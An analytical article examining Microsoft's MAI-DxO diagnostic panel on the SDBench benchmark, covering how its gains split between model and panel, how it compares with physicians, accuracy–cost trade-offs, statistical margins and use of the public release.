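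Users can choose how much effort GPT-5.5 puts into a problem, and a lower setting could produce a shorter work-up and a lower score.

A researcher could test the early-stopping explanation by adding one sentence to the baseline prompt that tells the model to name the strongest alternative diagnosis and rule it out before answering. If GPT-5.5's score then rose from 72% to around 80%, the original prompt would be the main reason for the drop.

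### How much comes from the model and how much from the panel

UA.News summarized the 2026 data as showing that the language models account for a significant part of the gain in accuracy and that the panel adds a separate effect. But the two effects overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

Suppose a developer begins with Gemini 2.5 Flash under the baseline prompt, at 46.4%, and ends with GPT-5 inside MAI-DxO, at 83.2%. The total gain is about 37 percentage points, but the share that belongs to the panel depends on which change comes first:

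| Order of the changes | Gain from the better model | Gain from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Better model first, then the panel | 32.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Panel first, then the better model | About 14 points | About 22 points |

This happens because either change can fix the same mistake. If Gemini 2.5 Flash misses a lymphoma because it stops testing too soon, a stronger model might keep testing, and so might Gemini 2.5 Flash inside the panel. The improvement on that patient then counts toward whichever change is made first.

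A stronger model is the better choice for a developer who can make only one of these changes. Plain GPT-5 scored about ten points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel. Its bill was about $8,400 per case, which may be more than the patient would pay with Flash.

According to SMARTmania, the *Science* paper argues that the panel can still help as models improve. Webtekno's *Microsoft’un Yapay Zekâsı, Doktorları Geride Bıraktı!* reports that the advantage persisted after the project moved from GPT-4.1 to stronger models. The scores of three successive OpenAI models on the journal cases support this. o3 got 78.6% with the baseline prompt and 81.9% with the no-budget panel. GPT-5 got 78.9% with the baseline prompt and a reported 83.2% with MAI-DxO. GPT-5.5 got 72% with the baseline prompt and a reported score of nearly 87% with MAI-DxO.

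Scores with the panel kept rising while scores without it didn't. Changes in the Gatekeeper or the Judge between the 2025 and 2026 studies could explain part of this, but not any difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, because the 2026 study tested both.

Another possible explanation for MAI-DxO's growing lead is that the baseline prompt suits newer models poorly and so lowers the scores used for comparison. With MAI-DxO, GPT-5.5 scored about 15 points higher than it did with the baseline prompt, but only about eight points higher than GPT-5 did with that prompt. On the emergency cases, where the baseline prompt worked well for GPT-5.5, MAI-DxO's advantage disappeared.

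### The missing control

To show that the panel itself produces the gains, a researcher would need to compare it with a good single prompt. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues compare MAI-DxO only with the short, plain baseline prompt. The gains that Сизов reports for 2026 are also measured against a short, plain prompt.

MAI-DxO differs from the baseline in several ways. It tells the model to avoid wasteful tests and look for contrary evidence, limits each turn to five questions or three tests, and makes the model write more before acting. Any of these differences could produce part of the gain, even without the five simulated doctors or their debate.

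The limit on tests per turn could account for a good part of the saving. Under the baseline prompt, a model can order ten tests at once, and all of them add to the cost even if the first result would have made the others unnecessary. MAI-DxO itself became cheaper when it made one request at a time.

Microsoft also put more work into MAI-DxO than into the baseline. It developed MAI-DxO on 248 journal cases and deliberately kept the baseline prompt minimal. Testing on the 56 hidden cases can't correct for this difference, because they come from the same journal series. A fair comparison would be with a single prompt that someone had improved on the same 248 cases for about as long.

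Such a prompt could fit most of the panel's advice into a few sentences. It could tell the model to keep a ranked list of three diseases, look for evidence against the top one, and check whether a question or a cheaper test would give the same information. It could also limit the model to three tests per turn and tell it to continue until further results were unlikely to change the diagnosis.

If GPT-5 got 83% of the journal cases right for $5,400 with this prompt, the advice would explain the gain, and developers could drop the roles. If GPT-5 stayed at 79% and still spent $8,400, the roles and the debate would explain it. A result in between seems most likely, perhaps with most of the saving and part of the accuracy gain.

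The ensemble got 85.5% of the cases right in 2025, compared with 81.9% for a single panel. It needs a separate control because combining several attempts often improves a language model's answers even without a panel. Running plain o3 several times, with a final step to choose among the diagnoses, would show how much of the ensemble's score comes from repetition.

A researcher could also remove one role at a time. If accuracy stayed the same without Dr. Challenger, it would be less likely that looking for contrary evidence improves accuracy. If test costs rose sharply without Dr. Stewardship, the saving would come mainly from telling the model to economize.

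At 15 cents per case, a full run of the 304 journal cases costs about $46, and a run with a model twenty times as expensive would still cost less than $1,000. The same comparison would be worth making for models that the *Science* paper doesn't cover, such as GPT-6 Astra. A high score inside MAI-DxO would show that the combination works, but finding out whether a newer model still needs the panel would also require runs with the baseline prompt and a well-written single prompt.

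## Comparing AI systems with physicians

In June 2025, Microsoft AI announced that MAI-DxO diagnosed NEJM cases correctly at a rate "more than four times higher" than experienced physicians. Those physicians were generalists who worked alone, from memory, in a chat window. In the 2026 study, some physicians could use books and the internet, and MAI-DxO diagnosed the journal cases correctly at 2.3 times their rate.

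### The 21 physicians of 2025

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians practicing in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half had 6 to 24 years.

The physicians started from the same abstracts as the AI systems and typed their requests to the same Gatekeeper. Each physician got cases from the hidden set of 56 in a random order, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right. They had no limit on time or tests, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible.

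The physicians completed about 36 cases each, for a total of 764 diagnoses, or nearly 14 per case. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests, at a cost of $2,963. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right.

The best physician got 41% right. If all 21 physicians had been equally skilled and had each done 36 cases, the chance of anyone scoring that high would have been only about 5%. So the physicians probably differed a good deal in ability, and their average is a poor guide to what a strong diagnostician can do. Even so, GPT-4o with the baseline prompt was more accurate than the best physician, at a lower cost.

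Physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate, although the relationship was weaker than among the language models. One possible reason is that some stopped too early. They made nearly 14 requests in 11.8 minutes, which left about 51 seconds to think of each request, type it and read the reply.

Microsoft's headline comparison set AI scores on all 304 cases beside physicians' scores on 56 of them. This was a poor presentation, but it didn't exaggerate the AI systems' advantage, because they scored slightly higher on the 56 cases than on the full set. In one experiment, MAI-DxO diagnosed 47 of the 56 correctly, while a physician with the group's average accuracy would have diagnosed about 11.

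### Why the physicians couldn't look anything up

Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and all other online sources of medical information, mainly because a search might bring up the original article. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which could contain hints. The researchers also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability rather than the quality of AI tools.

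These are good reasons to block a search engine, but they don't apply to a printed textbook, which describes Erdheim–Chester disease without revealing which patient has it. The Stack listed textbooks, colleagues and specialists among the resources the physicians had to do without. Shryock (2025), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges*, joked that Microsoft's AI was smarter than doctors, or at least "doctors who have to answer questions with limited resources".

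The doctors were not allowed to search for information, and the baseline prompt didn't give the language models a search tool either. But language models absorb a great deal of medical text in training, while doctors don't try to memorize every rare disease, because they expect to be able to look one up. A closed-book test on rare diseases is therefore largely a test of memory, and it would be surprising if the doctors did better than the models.

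The researchers could have avoided most of the problem by giving the physicians a fixed offline library of textbooks and guidelines. The physicians could then have checked, for example, which diseases thicken the tissue around the kidneys, without being able to look up the published answers.

### The 2026 physicians

The *Science* study had about 40 physicians, again all generalists. Punto Informatico describes them as family doctors and general internists who each worked alone. This time Microsoft tested physicians without references (closed-book) and with them (open-book). The open-book physicians could use medical books and online information, according to Anews' *Microsoft ai outperforms doctors in medical diagnosis study* (2026).

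| Physicians | Cases | Correct | MAI-DxO's score | MAI-DxO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, closed-book | 56 journal cases | 19.9% | 85.5% (best version, 304 cases) | 4.3 times |
| 2026, closed-book | Journal | About 22% | 83.2% | 3.7 times |
| 2026, open-book | Journal | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 times |
| 2026, open-book | Emergency | 46.8% | 80.3% | 1.7 times |

Physicians working closed-book got about a fifth of the journal cases right in both studies. The other study recruited its physicians separately and had roughly twice as many as the 2025 study, so the low score in 2025 was probably not due to an unusually weak group of doctors.

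IBTimes UK reports that the physicians examined the same journal cases as MAI-DxO, which would remove the mismatch between the 304 cases given to MAI-DxO and the 56 given to physicians. There were enough physicians to make this feasible, but few could have seen each case. If 40 physicians each completed 36 cases, the same number per physician as in 2025, they would produce 1,440 diagnoses. Covering the journal cases once with references and once without, and the emergency cases once, would take 933 diagnoses. Each case would then have one or two physicians per condition, compared with nearly 14 in 2025. That is enough for a good overall average, but not to distinguish a case that no physician would solve from one that a few would.

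The physicians' average spending also rose, to over $4,700 per case by one press account, nearly 60% more than in 2025. References may be part of the reason, because reading about more diseases gives a doctor more to test for. The cases were also different, and Microsoft may have used a different price list. Comparing physicians with and without references on the same cases, using one price list, would show how much the references added to spending.

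Microsoft claims that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'. Given the physicians' reported average of $4,700, that would be roughly $1,570 to $2,350 per case. But the version that got 83.2% of the journal cases right with GPT-5 cost about $5,400. Unless the physicians spent far more than their reported average on the journal cases, the saving must come from a cheaper version, perhaps the one that SMARTmania reported at 81% accuracy. MAI-DxO would then have beaten the physicians on both accuracy and cost, but not with the version that scored 83.2%.

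### How much the references helped

On the journal cases, physicians' accuracy was about 36% with references and 22% without them. This difference is a little under a quarter of the gap of about 61 percentage points between the closed-book physicians and MAI-DxO. Attributing the difference to the references assumes that the physicians in the two conditions were about equally skilled and had equally difficult cases.

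The 2025 ban on using textbooks and the internet made the doctors look worse, so "four times" was an unfair summary of how they compare with AI. But the ban accounts for less than half of the gap. Even with those resources, generalists working alone in this format do not match MAI-DxO.

The open-book result could overstate the physicians' diagnostic ability. If the 2026 physicians could search freely, they may have gotten a few cases right by finding the original article. This can't have happened very often, since they still missed nearly two-thirds of the cases.

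The emergency cases are a better match for the participating physicians. A family doctor would normally refer a patient with an unexplained mass around the heart, but hospital generalists routinely treat pneumonia and kidney infections. The open-book physicians got 46.8% of these cases right, and MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 points to about 34. This is probably the fairest comparison Microsoft has published. Reporting the hospital doctors' scores separately from the family doctors' would make it fairer still, because family doctors don't usually work up patients ill enough to be admitted.

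A lead of 34 points is still much larger than in some other comparisons. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The researchers gave the model the patients' profiles and histories, so it didn't have to ask for them. The patients and the grading also differed, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. But part of the physicians' trouble with SDBench may come from having to gather the facts of a case through a chat window.

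### No specialists, no colleagues and no referral

In ordinary practice, many of the NEJM patients would eventually see a specialist or a team. Punto Informatico pointed out that the 2026 study also lacked these specialists, so the open-book results do not address this part of the objection.

It is hard to predict how well specialists would do. A doctor who treats Erdheim–Chester disease would probably recognize it quickly from the 63-year-old woman's scans. But she came to the hospital with breathlessness and swelling, so she might well have seen a cardiologist first. A specialist whose patient has a disease outside their field may do no better than a generalist, and could do worse by looking for a disease they usually treat.

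Consulting colleagues could greatly improve doctors' results. Suppose three doctors each have a 36% chance of solving a case. If their chances were independent, at least one of them would be right 74% of the time. The real figure would be lower because a case that is hard for one doctor tends to be hard for the others, and the group would also have to recognize the right answer. But if the doctors worked together, one doctor's question might also give another the missing clue.

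MAI-DxO had something of an advantage over the physicians in the 2025 comparison, because its top score came from an ensemble of simulated panels, while each physician worked alone and had one attempt.

Researchers could use the 2025 data to estimate roughly how well groups of doctors diagnose, because each case has nearly 14 diagnoses from different physicians. They could draw random groups of three and count how often at least one member was right and how often the majority was. This would take little work, but it would still test generalists working without books.

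The lack of a referral option also affects how doctors are graded on SDBench. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complex cancer, where a primary care physician forms some initial ideas and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests. That is good care in practice, but SDBench accepts only a final diagnosis.

A generalist's SDBench score can be far below the share of their patients who are eventually diagnosed, because it doesn't count diagnoses made after referral. Suppose a generalist diagnoses 36 of 100 patients correctly and refers 50 of the others to a suitable specialist, who correctly diagnoses 60% of those. Together they diagnose 66 patients, but SDBench would record 36%. The referrals would, however, take additional time and money.

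### The chat window and the stakes

Doctors don't usually work by typing questions to a language model, whereas language models work almost entirely by exchanging text. Some of the physicians' errors may therefore come from the format, for example if the Gatekeeper refused an order because it was too vague.

Nori and colleagues randomized the order of the cases, so it is fairly easy to check whether the physicians' performance changed as they worked through them. If they did better on their last ten cases than on their first ten, unfamiliarity with the format was probably holding them back. If they did worse, they may have been getting tired or bored. Nobody told them their results along the way, so they can't have improved by learning which kinds of answers were correct.

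The physicians' motivation is harder to assess. A doctor with a seriously ill patient will often read about the case in the evening, wait for a result or phone a colleague. In the 2025 study, a wrong answer would harm nobody and there was always another case to get through, so a physician might reasonably give their best guess after ten minutes and move on. A language model puts about the same effort into its three-hundredth case as its first.

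Low effort by physicians could explain many missed diagnoses on the easier cases. It seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between physicians and AI systems on the hardest cases, where the physician may never have heard of the disease. Paying physicians a bonus for each correct diagnosis and limiting them to a few cases a day would show how much their effort affects the results.

### Doctors working with AI

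Neither study included a group of physicians who could use an AI system. Nori and colleagues (2025) excluded AI tools to measure the physicians' own ability, which makes sense for a baseline. But a hospital considering such a system mainly wants to know how well its doctors would diagnose with it.

The existing scores don't show how well a doctor and an AI system would do together. Suppose the AI is right in 83 of 100 cases, and a doctor reviews each diagnosis. The doctor rejects 10% of the correct diagnoses and 20% of the incorrect ones, and finds the right answer for about a third of the incorrect ones rejected. Together they get roughly 76 cases right, which is more than twice the 36 the doctor gets right alone but seven fewer than the AI alone. The pair could outperform the AI if the doctor were better at spotting its mistakes, a skill SDBench hasn't measured.

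Testing physicians who have AI help is practical. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested clinicians on NEJM cases with and without an AI model, giving them the whole case at once. Making the same comparison on SDBench would also show whether AI advice leads doctors to order better tests or only more tests.

### Microsoft's reply

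Nori and colleagues accept most of these limits. They call their physician results a "first-order approximation" and acknowledge that real doctors search, read, refer patients and ask colleagues. They defend recruiting generalists by arguing that the NEJM cases cover almost the whole of medicine, a range no single doctor could master. They also argue that language models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team.

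Microsoft's headline result, that its system beat individual doctors by a factor of four, is much less surprising than it sounds if it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to solve these cases. Microsoft has not compared its system with a hospital team, which may be the right comparison. In the journal cases, the treating hospital did eventually reach the published diagnosis, usually with several specialists and a pathologist, and often at considerable expense.

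Comparing an AI system with a single generalist is easier to defend where no team of physicians is available. It is the right comparison for a patient whose only alternative is one overworked generalist. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health division, told reporters that the biggest problem in healthcare is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply, according to Punto Informatico. Nori and colleagues similarly mention clinicians in remote and under-resourced settings.

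But a clinic without specialists may also lack an MRI scanner and a laboratory for genetic tests. MAI-DxO diagnosed the 63-year-old woman with a CT-guided biopsy and a genetic test on the tissue, and a small rural clinic could do neither. To support the argument about remote clinics, Microsoft would need to rerun the cases for both the physicians and MAI-DxO with only the tests such a clinic can offer. Both scores would fall, and it isn't obvious which would fall more.

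### A fairer comparison

A better study would put several kinds of doctors, and the AI system, through the same cases:

| Who diagnoses the patient | What the result would tell a hospital |
|---|---|
| A generalist with references | How its doctors do now when they work alone |
| A specialist with references | Whether MAI-DxO matches the expert who would normally see the patient |
| A generalist and two specialists together | Whether it matches a hospital team |
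| A generalist with references and MAI-DxO | What its doctors would gain from using the system |
| MAI-DxO alone | Whether the doctor adds anything |

The choice of specialist must not give away the diagnosis. If the researchers sent every lymphoma case to a lymphoma expert, the expert would start with a large hint. An independent doctor should therefore choose the specialty from the case abstract alone, as a generalist making a referral would. The team should choose its own two specialists after the first round of questions and be charged for an extra visit for each.

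The cases also need to be new to everyone. The journal could give the researchers its articles before publication, so that no model could have trained on them and no search could find them. Physicians in the groups working without AI could then use anything on the internet except chatbots and AI summaries. The journal publishes fewer than 40 new cases a year, so collecting them for about a year would yield perhaps 35. Another 85 could come from the emergency records, after clinicians had checked the reference diagnoses.

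All the physicians should first work through the five invented practice cases in the public release, so that they aren't learning the format on cases that count. They should have no quota and should earn more for a correct diagnosis. The cases should be rotated so that each one reaches every group but no physician sees the same case twice.

With one attempt per group, each case would need six physicians, so 120 cases would require 720 sessions. At half an hour each, the sessions would take 360 hours of physicians' time, compared with about 150 in the 2025 study. At $200 an hour, that time would cost $72,000 before bonuses.

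If exactly one of the two groups got the diagnosis right in about 30% of cases, a study of this size would have a margin of error of around ten percentage points on the difference in their accuracy. It could show whether specialists or teams remove most of MAI-DxO's lead, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a team at 78% accuracy from MAI-DxO at 83%.

If there were money for only two groups of physicians, the most useful pair would be generalists with references and generalists with both references and MAI-DxO. With 240 sessions split between these groups, the researchers could repeat each case with different doctors and still spend less than on the full design.

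## Reading accuracy and cost together

SDBench reports each agent's accuracy and average bill. An agent with higher accuracy and a lower bill than another is better on these measures. But the more accurate agent often has the higher bill, and then a hospital has to decide how much the extra correct diagnoses are worth.

### The accuracy–cost frontier

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and cost, and better on at least one of them. The accuracy–cost frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. These are the main 2025 results, from cheapest to most expensive:

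| Result | Correct | Average cost | What dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 | Nothing |
| GPT-4o, baseline prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 | Budgeted MAI-DxO |
| Physicians (56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 | Budgeted MAI-DxO and GPT-4o |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | Nothing |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | Nothing |
| o3, baseline prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 | All three versions of MAI-DxO |

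The three versions of MAI-DxO make up the frontier among these six. Nori and colleagues describe their system as more accurate than the alternatives at every price, and these averages are consistent with that claim.

An agent can be on the frontier without being good, though. MAI-DxO's Question Only version can't order tests, so it costs $300 per case. Hardly any agent can cost less, so this version is probably on the frontier no matter how few patients it diagnoses correctly.

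The frontier also depends on which costs the benchmark counts. On the 56 hidden cases, making one request at a time dominated sending requests in batches, but it might not have if the benchmark had included the cost of waiting for results.

### One headline, two configurations

The abstract of the 2025 preprint reports 80% accuracy with costs 20% lower than physicians', and separately reports 85.5% accuracy for the version set up for maximum accuracy. Some press coverage combined the 85.5% accuracy with the 20% saving. For example, the headline of Ticong's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* (2025) continues "85.5% Accuracy, 20% Cheaper Than Doctors".

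No reported version achieved both the 85.5% accuracy and the cost saving. The ensemble reached that accuracy but cost about 2.4 times as much as the physicians, while the saving came from the budgeted version.

The ensemble could still be worth the extra cost. It cost $4,221 more per patient than the physicians did and correctly diagnosed about 66 more patients in every 100, or roughly $6,400 for each additional correct diagnosis.

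The roughly 20% saving is uncertain because the physicians' average cost covers the 56 hidden cases, while the average for MAI-DxO's budgeted version covers all 304. MAI-DxO averaged $5,084 on the hidden cases when it sent requests in batches. If that was the no-budget version, as seems likely, it cost 7% more on those cases than on the full set. Adding 7% to the budgeted version's average cost would reduce its saving from 19% to 13%.

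IBTimes UK repeated the mistake in its coverage of the 2026 paper. It reported 83.2% accuracy alongside test costs of a third to a half of the physicians', although the version with that accuracy apparently had higher test costs than the physicians did. The Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, in *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı*, correctly reported that the highest accuracy and the lowest cost come from different settings, and that the cost-conscious setting got about 81% of the cases right.

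### What one more correct diagnosis costs

The cost of an additional correct diagnosis is the difference in average cost between two versions, divided by the difference in accuracy. The no-budget version cost $2,339 more per case than the budgeted one and was 2.0 percentage points more accurate:

$2,339 / 0.020 ≈ $117,000

In other words, treating 100 patients with the no-budget version would cost about $234,000 more and give two more of them the right diagnosis. The ensemble cost another $2,449 per case and added 3.6 points:

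$2,449 / 0.036 ≈ $68,000

Normally the cheap gains come first and each further one costs more. Here the first step is the more expensive one, which makes the middle version poor value. A hospital could beat it with a lottery that sent 51% of patients to the budgeted version and 49% to the ensemble. The average cost would be $4,735, the same as for the no-budget version, but the accuracy would be higher:

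0.51 × 79.9% + 0.49 × 85.5% ≈ 82.6%

Health economists call this extended dominance, because a mix of two options beats a third that neither dominates alone. A real hospital wouldn't assign patients at random, and would probably do better still by using the ensemble only for patients whose first diagnosis looked doubtful.

The lottery's lead is 0.7 points, or about two cases in 304. Three more correct diagnoses would have put the no-budget version ahead, so another run of the same cases could reverse the result.

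The 2026 comparison between the panel and the baseline prompt was simpler because it involved no trade-off between accuracy and cost. UA.News reported that, on the journal cases, MAI-DxO on GPT-5 was more accurate than plain GPT-5 and cost about $3,000 less.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the same happened with GPT-5.5 on these cases, where MAI-DxO was much more accurate and cost slightly less. The magazine gives no dollar amount for GPT-5.5, so it isn't clear whether MAI-DxO on GPT-5.5 dominates MAI-DxO on GPT-5 or costs more.

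MAI-DxO on GPT-5 was more accurate than the 2026 physicians but also cost more. It cost about $5,400 per case, while the physicians averaged a little over $4,700, according to one press account. If that average applies to the journal cases, each additional correct diagnosis cost about $1,500, which is very little for a patient with a serious illness.

The cost of moving from the cheaper 2026 version to the 83.2% version is harder to estimate. If the cheaper version is the one that cost a third to a half as much as the physicians, it cost between $1,570 and $2,350. Each additional correct diagnosis would then cost between $110,000 and $230,000, allowing for rounding in the cheaper version's 81% accuracy. As in 2025, the cheapest good version already gets most of the diagnoses right, and the last few points of accuracy are very expensive.

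### How precise the accuracy figures are

A benchmark score would change somewhat if the journal had happened to publish different cases. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n cases is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±4.5 points on 304 cases, ±4.3 points on the 325 emergency cases and ±10.5 points on the 56 hidden cases. A score of 80% on the hidden set is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 90%.

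Nori and colleagues pool the validation and test cases in the public release. This narrows the margin of error, but it includes cases that developers may have used to choose between versions of their system. Reporting the test score separately as well would let readers check whether the result holds on the test cases alone.

The margin accounts only for chance. It leaves out, for example, errors in the emergency cases' reference diagnoses. Adding more cases with the same error rate would shrink the margin without making the score more accurate.

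### Testing a difference between two systems

Because both systems worked on the same cases, the margins of error around their separate scores are a poor guide to whether one is better. Both will probably solve an easy case. Only the cases that one system solved and the other missed show a difference in accuracy.

Nori and colleagues used a paired permutation test. For each case, a computer swaps the two systems' results or leaves them as they are, with equal probability. It then recalculates the difference in accuracy across all cases. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often random swapping produces a gain at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, often defined as less than 5% of the time, chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

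With o3, the no-budget panel got 249 cases right and the baseline prompt got 239. The preprint doesn't say how many cases only one of them solved, and that number matters a great deal:

| Solved only by the panel | Solved only by plain o3 | Chance of a gain this large from random swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2% |
| 20 | 10 | 5% |
| 35 | 25 | 12% |

The panel leads by ten cases in every row. This lead is convincing when the two systems rarely disagree, but much less so when they disagree often, because a lead of ten can then easily arise by chance.

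Nori and colleagues found that the accuracy gain on o3 was not statistically significant, but the panel may still have had an effect. With the 60 disagreements in the last row, the result would be compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about eight. The ensemble's lead of 21 cases over plain o3 was significant (p < 0.005).

The cost reduction on o3 was also significant at that level. Most cases contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy, because both systems get them right or both get them wrong, but nearly every case contributes to the difference in cost. The panel saved an average of $3,115 per case. For chance to explain a saving that large over 304 cases, the difference in cost between the two systems would have to vary from case to case by about $27,000, more than three times the average cost of a case for plain o3.

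The 2026 gain on GPT-5 was 13 cases. Random swapping would produce a gain that large about 3% of the time if the two setups disagreed on 41 cases, and about 6% if they disagreed on 61. A report of the gain should therefore include the number of disagreements.

### Why 764 diagnoses are not 764 independent results

The physicians in the 2025 study made 764 diagnoses and got 19.9% right. Putting 764 into the formula gives a margin of 2.8 points, which is much too small.

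The formula assumes that the 764 diagnoses are independent, but they cover only 56 patients, with nearly 14 physicians per patient. If a patient has a disease that most generalists have never seen, almost all 14 will miss it, and the later wrong answers add little to the first few. The diagnoses also come from only 21 physicians, and a strong diagnostician will be right more often than a weak one across all their cases.

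Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

effective size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of diagnoses, m is the number per patient, and ρ measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different patients) to 1 (all right or all wrong). If ρ were 0.3, the 764 diagnoses would be equivalent to about 160 independent ones, and the margin would be about six points. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 56, and the margin about 10.5 points. Differences in skill between physicians would widen the margin a little.

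Even with the widest of these margins, the physicians remain far below MAI-DxO. The margins matter more for small differences. For example, the difference between the physicians who worked from memory in 2025 (19.9%) and those who did so in 2026 (about 22%) could easily be chance.

The 2026 scores may also come from different sets of cases. IBTimes UK reports that the physicians worked on the same journal cases as MAI-DxO, but Türkiye Gazetesi reports more specifically that their 36.1% comes from the 56 hidden cases. MAI-DxO's 83.2% can't come from a single run on those 56, since 46 correct would be 82.1% and 47 would be 83.9%. If Türkiye Gazetesi is right, the report again compares a score on 304 cases with a score on 56, and the margin of error on the physicians' 36.1% could be as large as 13 points.

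### What an average bill hides

Very different patterns of spending can produce the same average cost. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO averaged $2,396 per patient. It might have spent close to that on every patient, or $1,500 on nine patients in ten and $10,460 on the tenth. In the second pattern, a few patients go through many tests.

The cost of a single case can be far from the average. In the hand sanitizer case, MAI-DxO spent $795, about a sixth of the no-budget version's average, and plain o3 spent $3,431, less than half its average.

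A few expensive cases can also determine the result of a cost comparison. The budgeted version cost $567 less per case than the physicians, or about $172,000 less over 304 cases. Ten work-ups that each cost $17,000 more would have offset nearly all of that saving. The median bill, which half the cases exceed, would show the cost of a typical case, and the average of the most expensive tenth would show how high the largest bills run.

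It would also help to report costs separately for correct and wrong diagnoses. An agent that spends heavily on hard cases and solves them is using the money well. Another agent with the same accuracy and average cost might spend most of its money on patients it misdiagnoses.

### Why cost per correct diagnosis misleads

Dividing an agent's average cost by its accuracy gives its cost per correct diagnosis, which seems a convenient way to rank agents. This cost is about $3,000 for the budgeted version, $5,568 for GPT-4o with the baseline prompt, $5,781 for the no-budget version and $8,402 for the ensemble.

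GPT-4o therefore ranks above the no-budget version, although it got 99 fewer of the 304 cases right. An agent can do well on this measure by spending very little and often being wrong. The Question Only version costs $300, so it would match the budgeted version if it got 10% of its cases right, though few patients would consider the two equally good.

The measure fails because it assigns no cost to a missed diagnosis. A hospital that leaves 90 of every 100 patients undiagnosed hasn't saved money, because those patients are still ill and will need more tests.

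### Putting a value on a correct diagnosis

A better way to choose is to put a value on a correct diagnosis, as in the earlier example with two tests, and compare the versions by value minus cost:

| Value of a correct diagnosis | Budgeted | No budget | Ensemble | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $13,584 | $11,645 | $9,916 | Budgeted |
| $100,000 | $77,504 | $77,165 | $78,316 | Ensemble |
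| $200,000 | $157,404 | $159,065 | $163,816 | Ensemble |

The ensemble costs $4,788 more than the budgeted version and is 5.6 points more accurate, so it is the better of the two only if each additional correct diagnosis is worth more than about $85,500 ($4,788 / 0.056). The no-budget version is never the best of the three, because it beats the budgeted version only above $117,000, where the ensemble is better than both.

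The $85,500 threshold is uncertain because it depends on 17 additional correct diagnoses. If the two versions disagreed on 45 cases, the threshold could plausibly be from $50,000 to $370,000. A hospital that valued a correct diagnosis at $20,000 could choose the budgeted version with some confidence, but one that valued it at $100,000 would have little basis for choosing either version.

The right value for a correct diagnosis depends on the patient. Finding a treatable lymphoma may save a life, while naming a virus that will clear up by itself changes very little. A hospital could use both versions, with a high value for patients who might have a dangerous, treatable disease and a low one for the rest.

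### What a report should state

A report of results on a benchmark like SDBench should give:

- the accuracy and average cost of the same configuration, side by side
- which cases each agent worked on, how many there were, and whether the developers had seen them
- a margin of error for each score, adjusted for repeated cases and repeated physicians
- for any two systems run on the same cases, how many cases each solved that the other missed
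- the median bill and the average of the most expensive tenth, with correct and wrong diagnoses shown separately
- the cost of each additional correct diagnosis between neighboring configurations
- the models that served as Gatekeeper and Judge, and the price list

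## Using the public version or another benchmark

SDBench had no public version when Microsoft AI announced its first results in June 2025. On 22 October 2026, the day the *Science* paper appeared, Infobae still described an open-source release as a plan. Two days later, KultureGeek reported that Microsoft was publishing parts of the benchmark.

### What Microsoft released

The release contains the code that takes a case from abstract to diagnosis, the prompts for the Gatekeeper and the Judge, a baseline agent, the costing step and five synthetic cases. The baseline agent is a short program that gives a language model its instructions and passes the model's requests to the Gatekeeper. A tester can use a different model or replace the whole agent.

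MAI-DxO does not appear to be part of the release. Nori and colleagues link only to the baseline agent's prompt and code, and the tools KultureGeek lists supply information, grade diagnoses and estimate costs. An outside team can therefore test plain GPT-5 under Microsoft's conditions, but it would have to write its own panel to check what the panel adds. It can also try a carefully written single prompt, the control missing from the 2025 study, and compare the result with MAI-DxO's published scores.

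A first run takes only a few commands. By default, the software tests GPT-5 on the synthetic cases through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Users can also open the code in a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) and ask it to run SDBench on a particular model. The agent then asks for any missing choices, such as the case set and the configuration. These choices determine whether the score can be compared with other people's, so it is better to make them beforehand than to accept the agent's suggestions.

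The five synthetic cases are useful for checking that the software works, but there are too few to measure a model's ability reliably. An agent that solves four of the five could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Nori and colleagues tell users not to report diagnostic performance on these cases.

### Getting the real cases

A tester needs a license from NEJM to use the journal cases. The emergency cases are on PhysioNet, a site that distributes medical research data. *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) states that access to the underlying emergency database requires registration, an identity check and training. Users of the SDBench version must also accept a data use agreement. The demo is an open sample of the same database. It shows what the raw records look like, but it can't replace the SDBench cases.

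Researchers who derive a data set or a model from MIMIC records should treat it as containing sensitive information and share it only through PhysioNet, under the original agreement. This applies to a model trained on the emergency cases, and probably also to the transcripts of an SDBench run, since the Gatekeeper's answers quote the patient's record.

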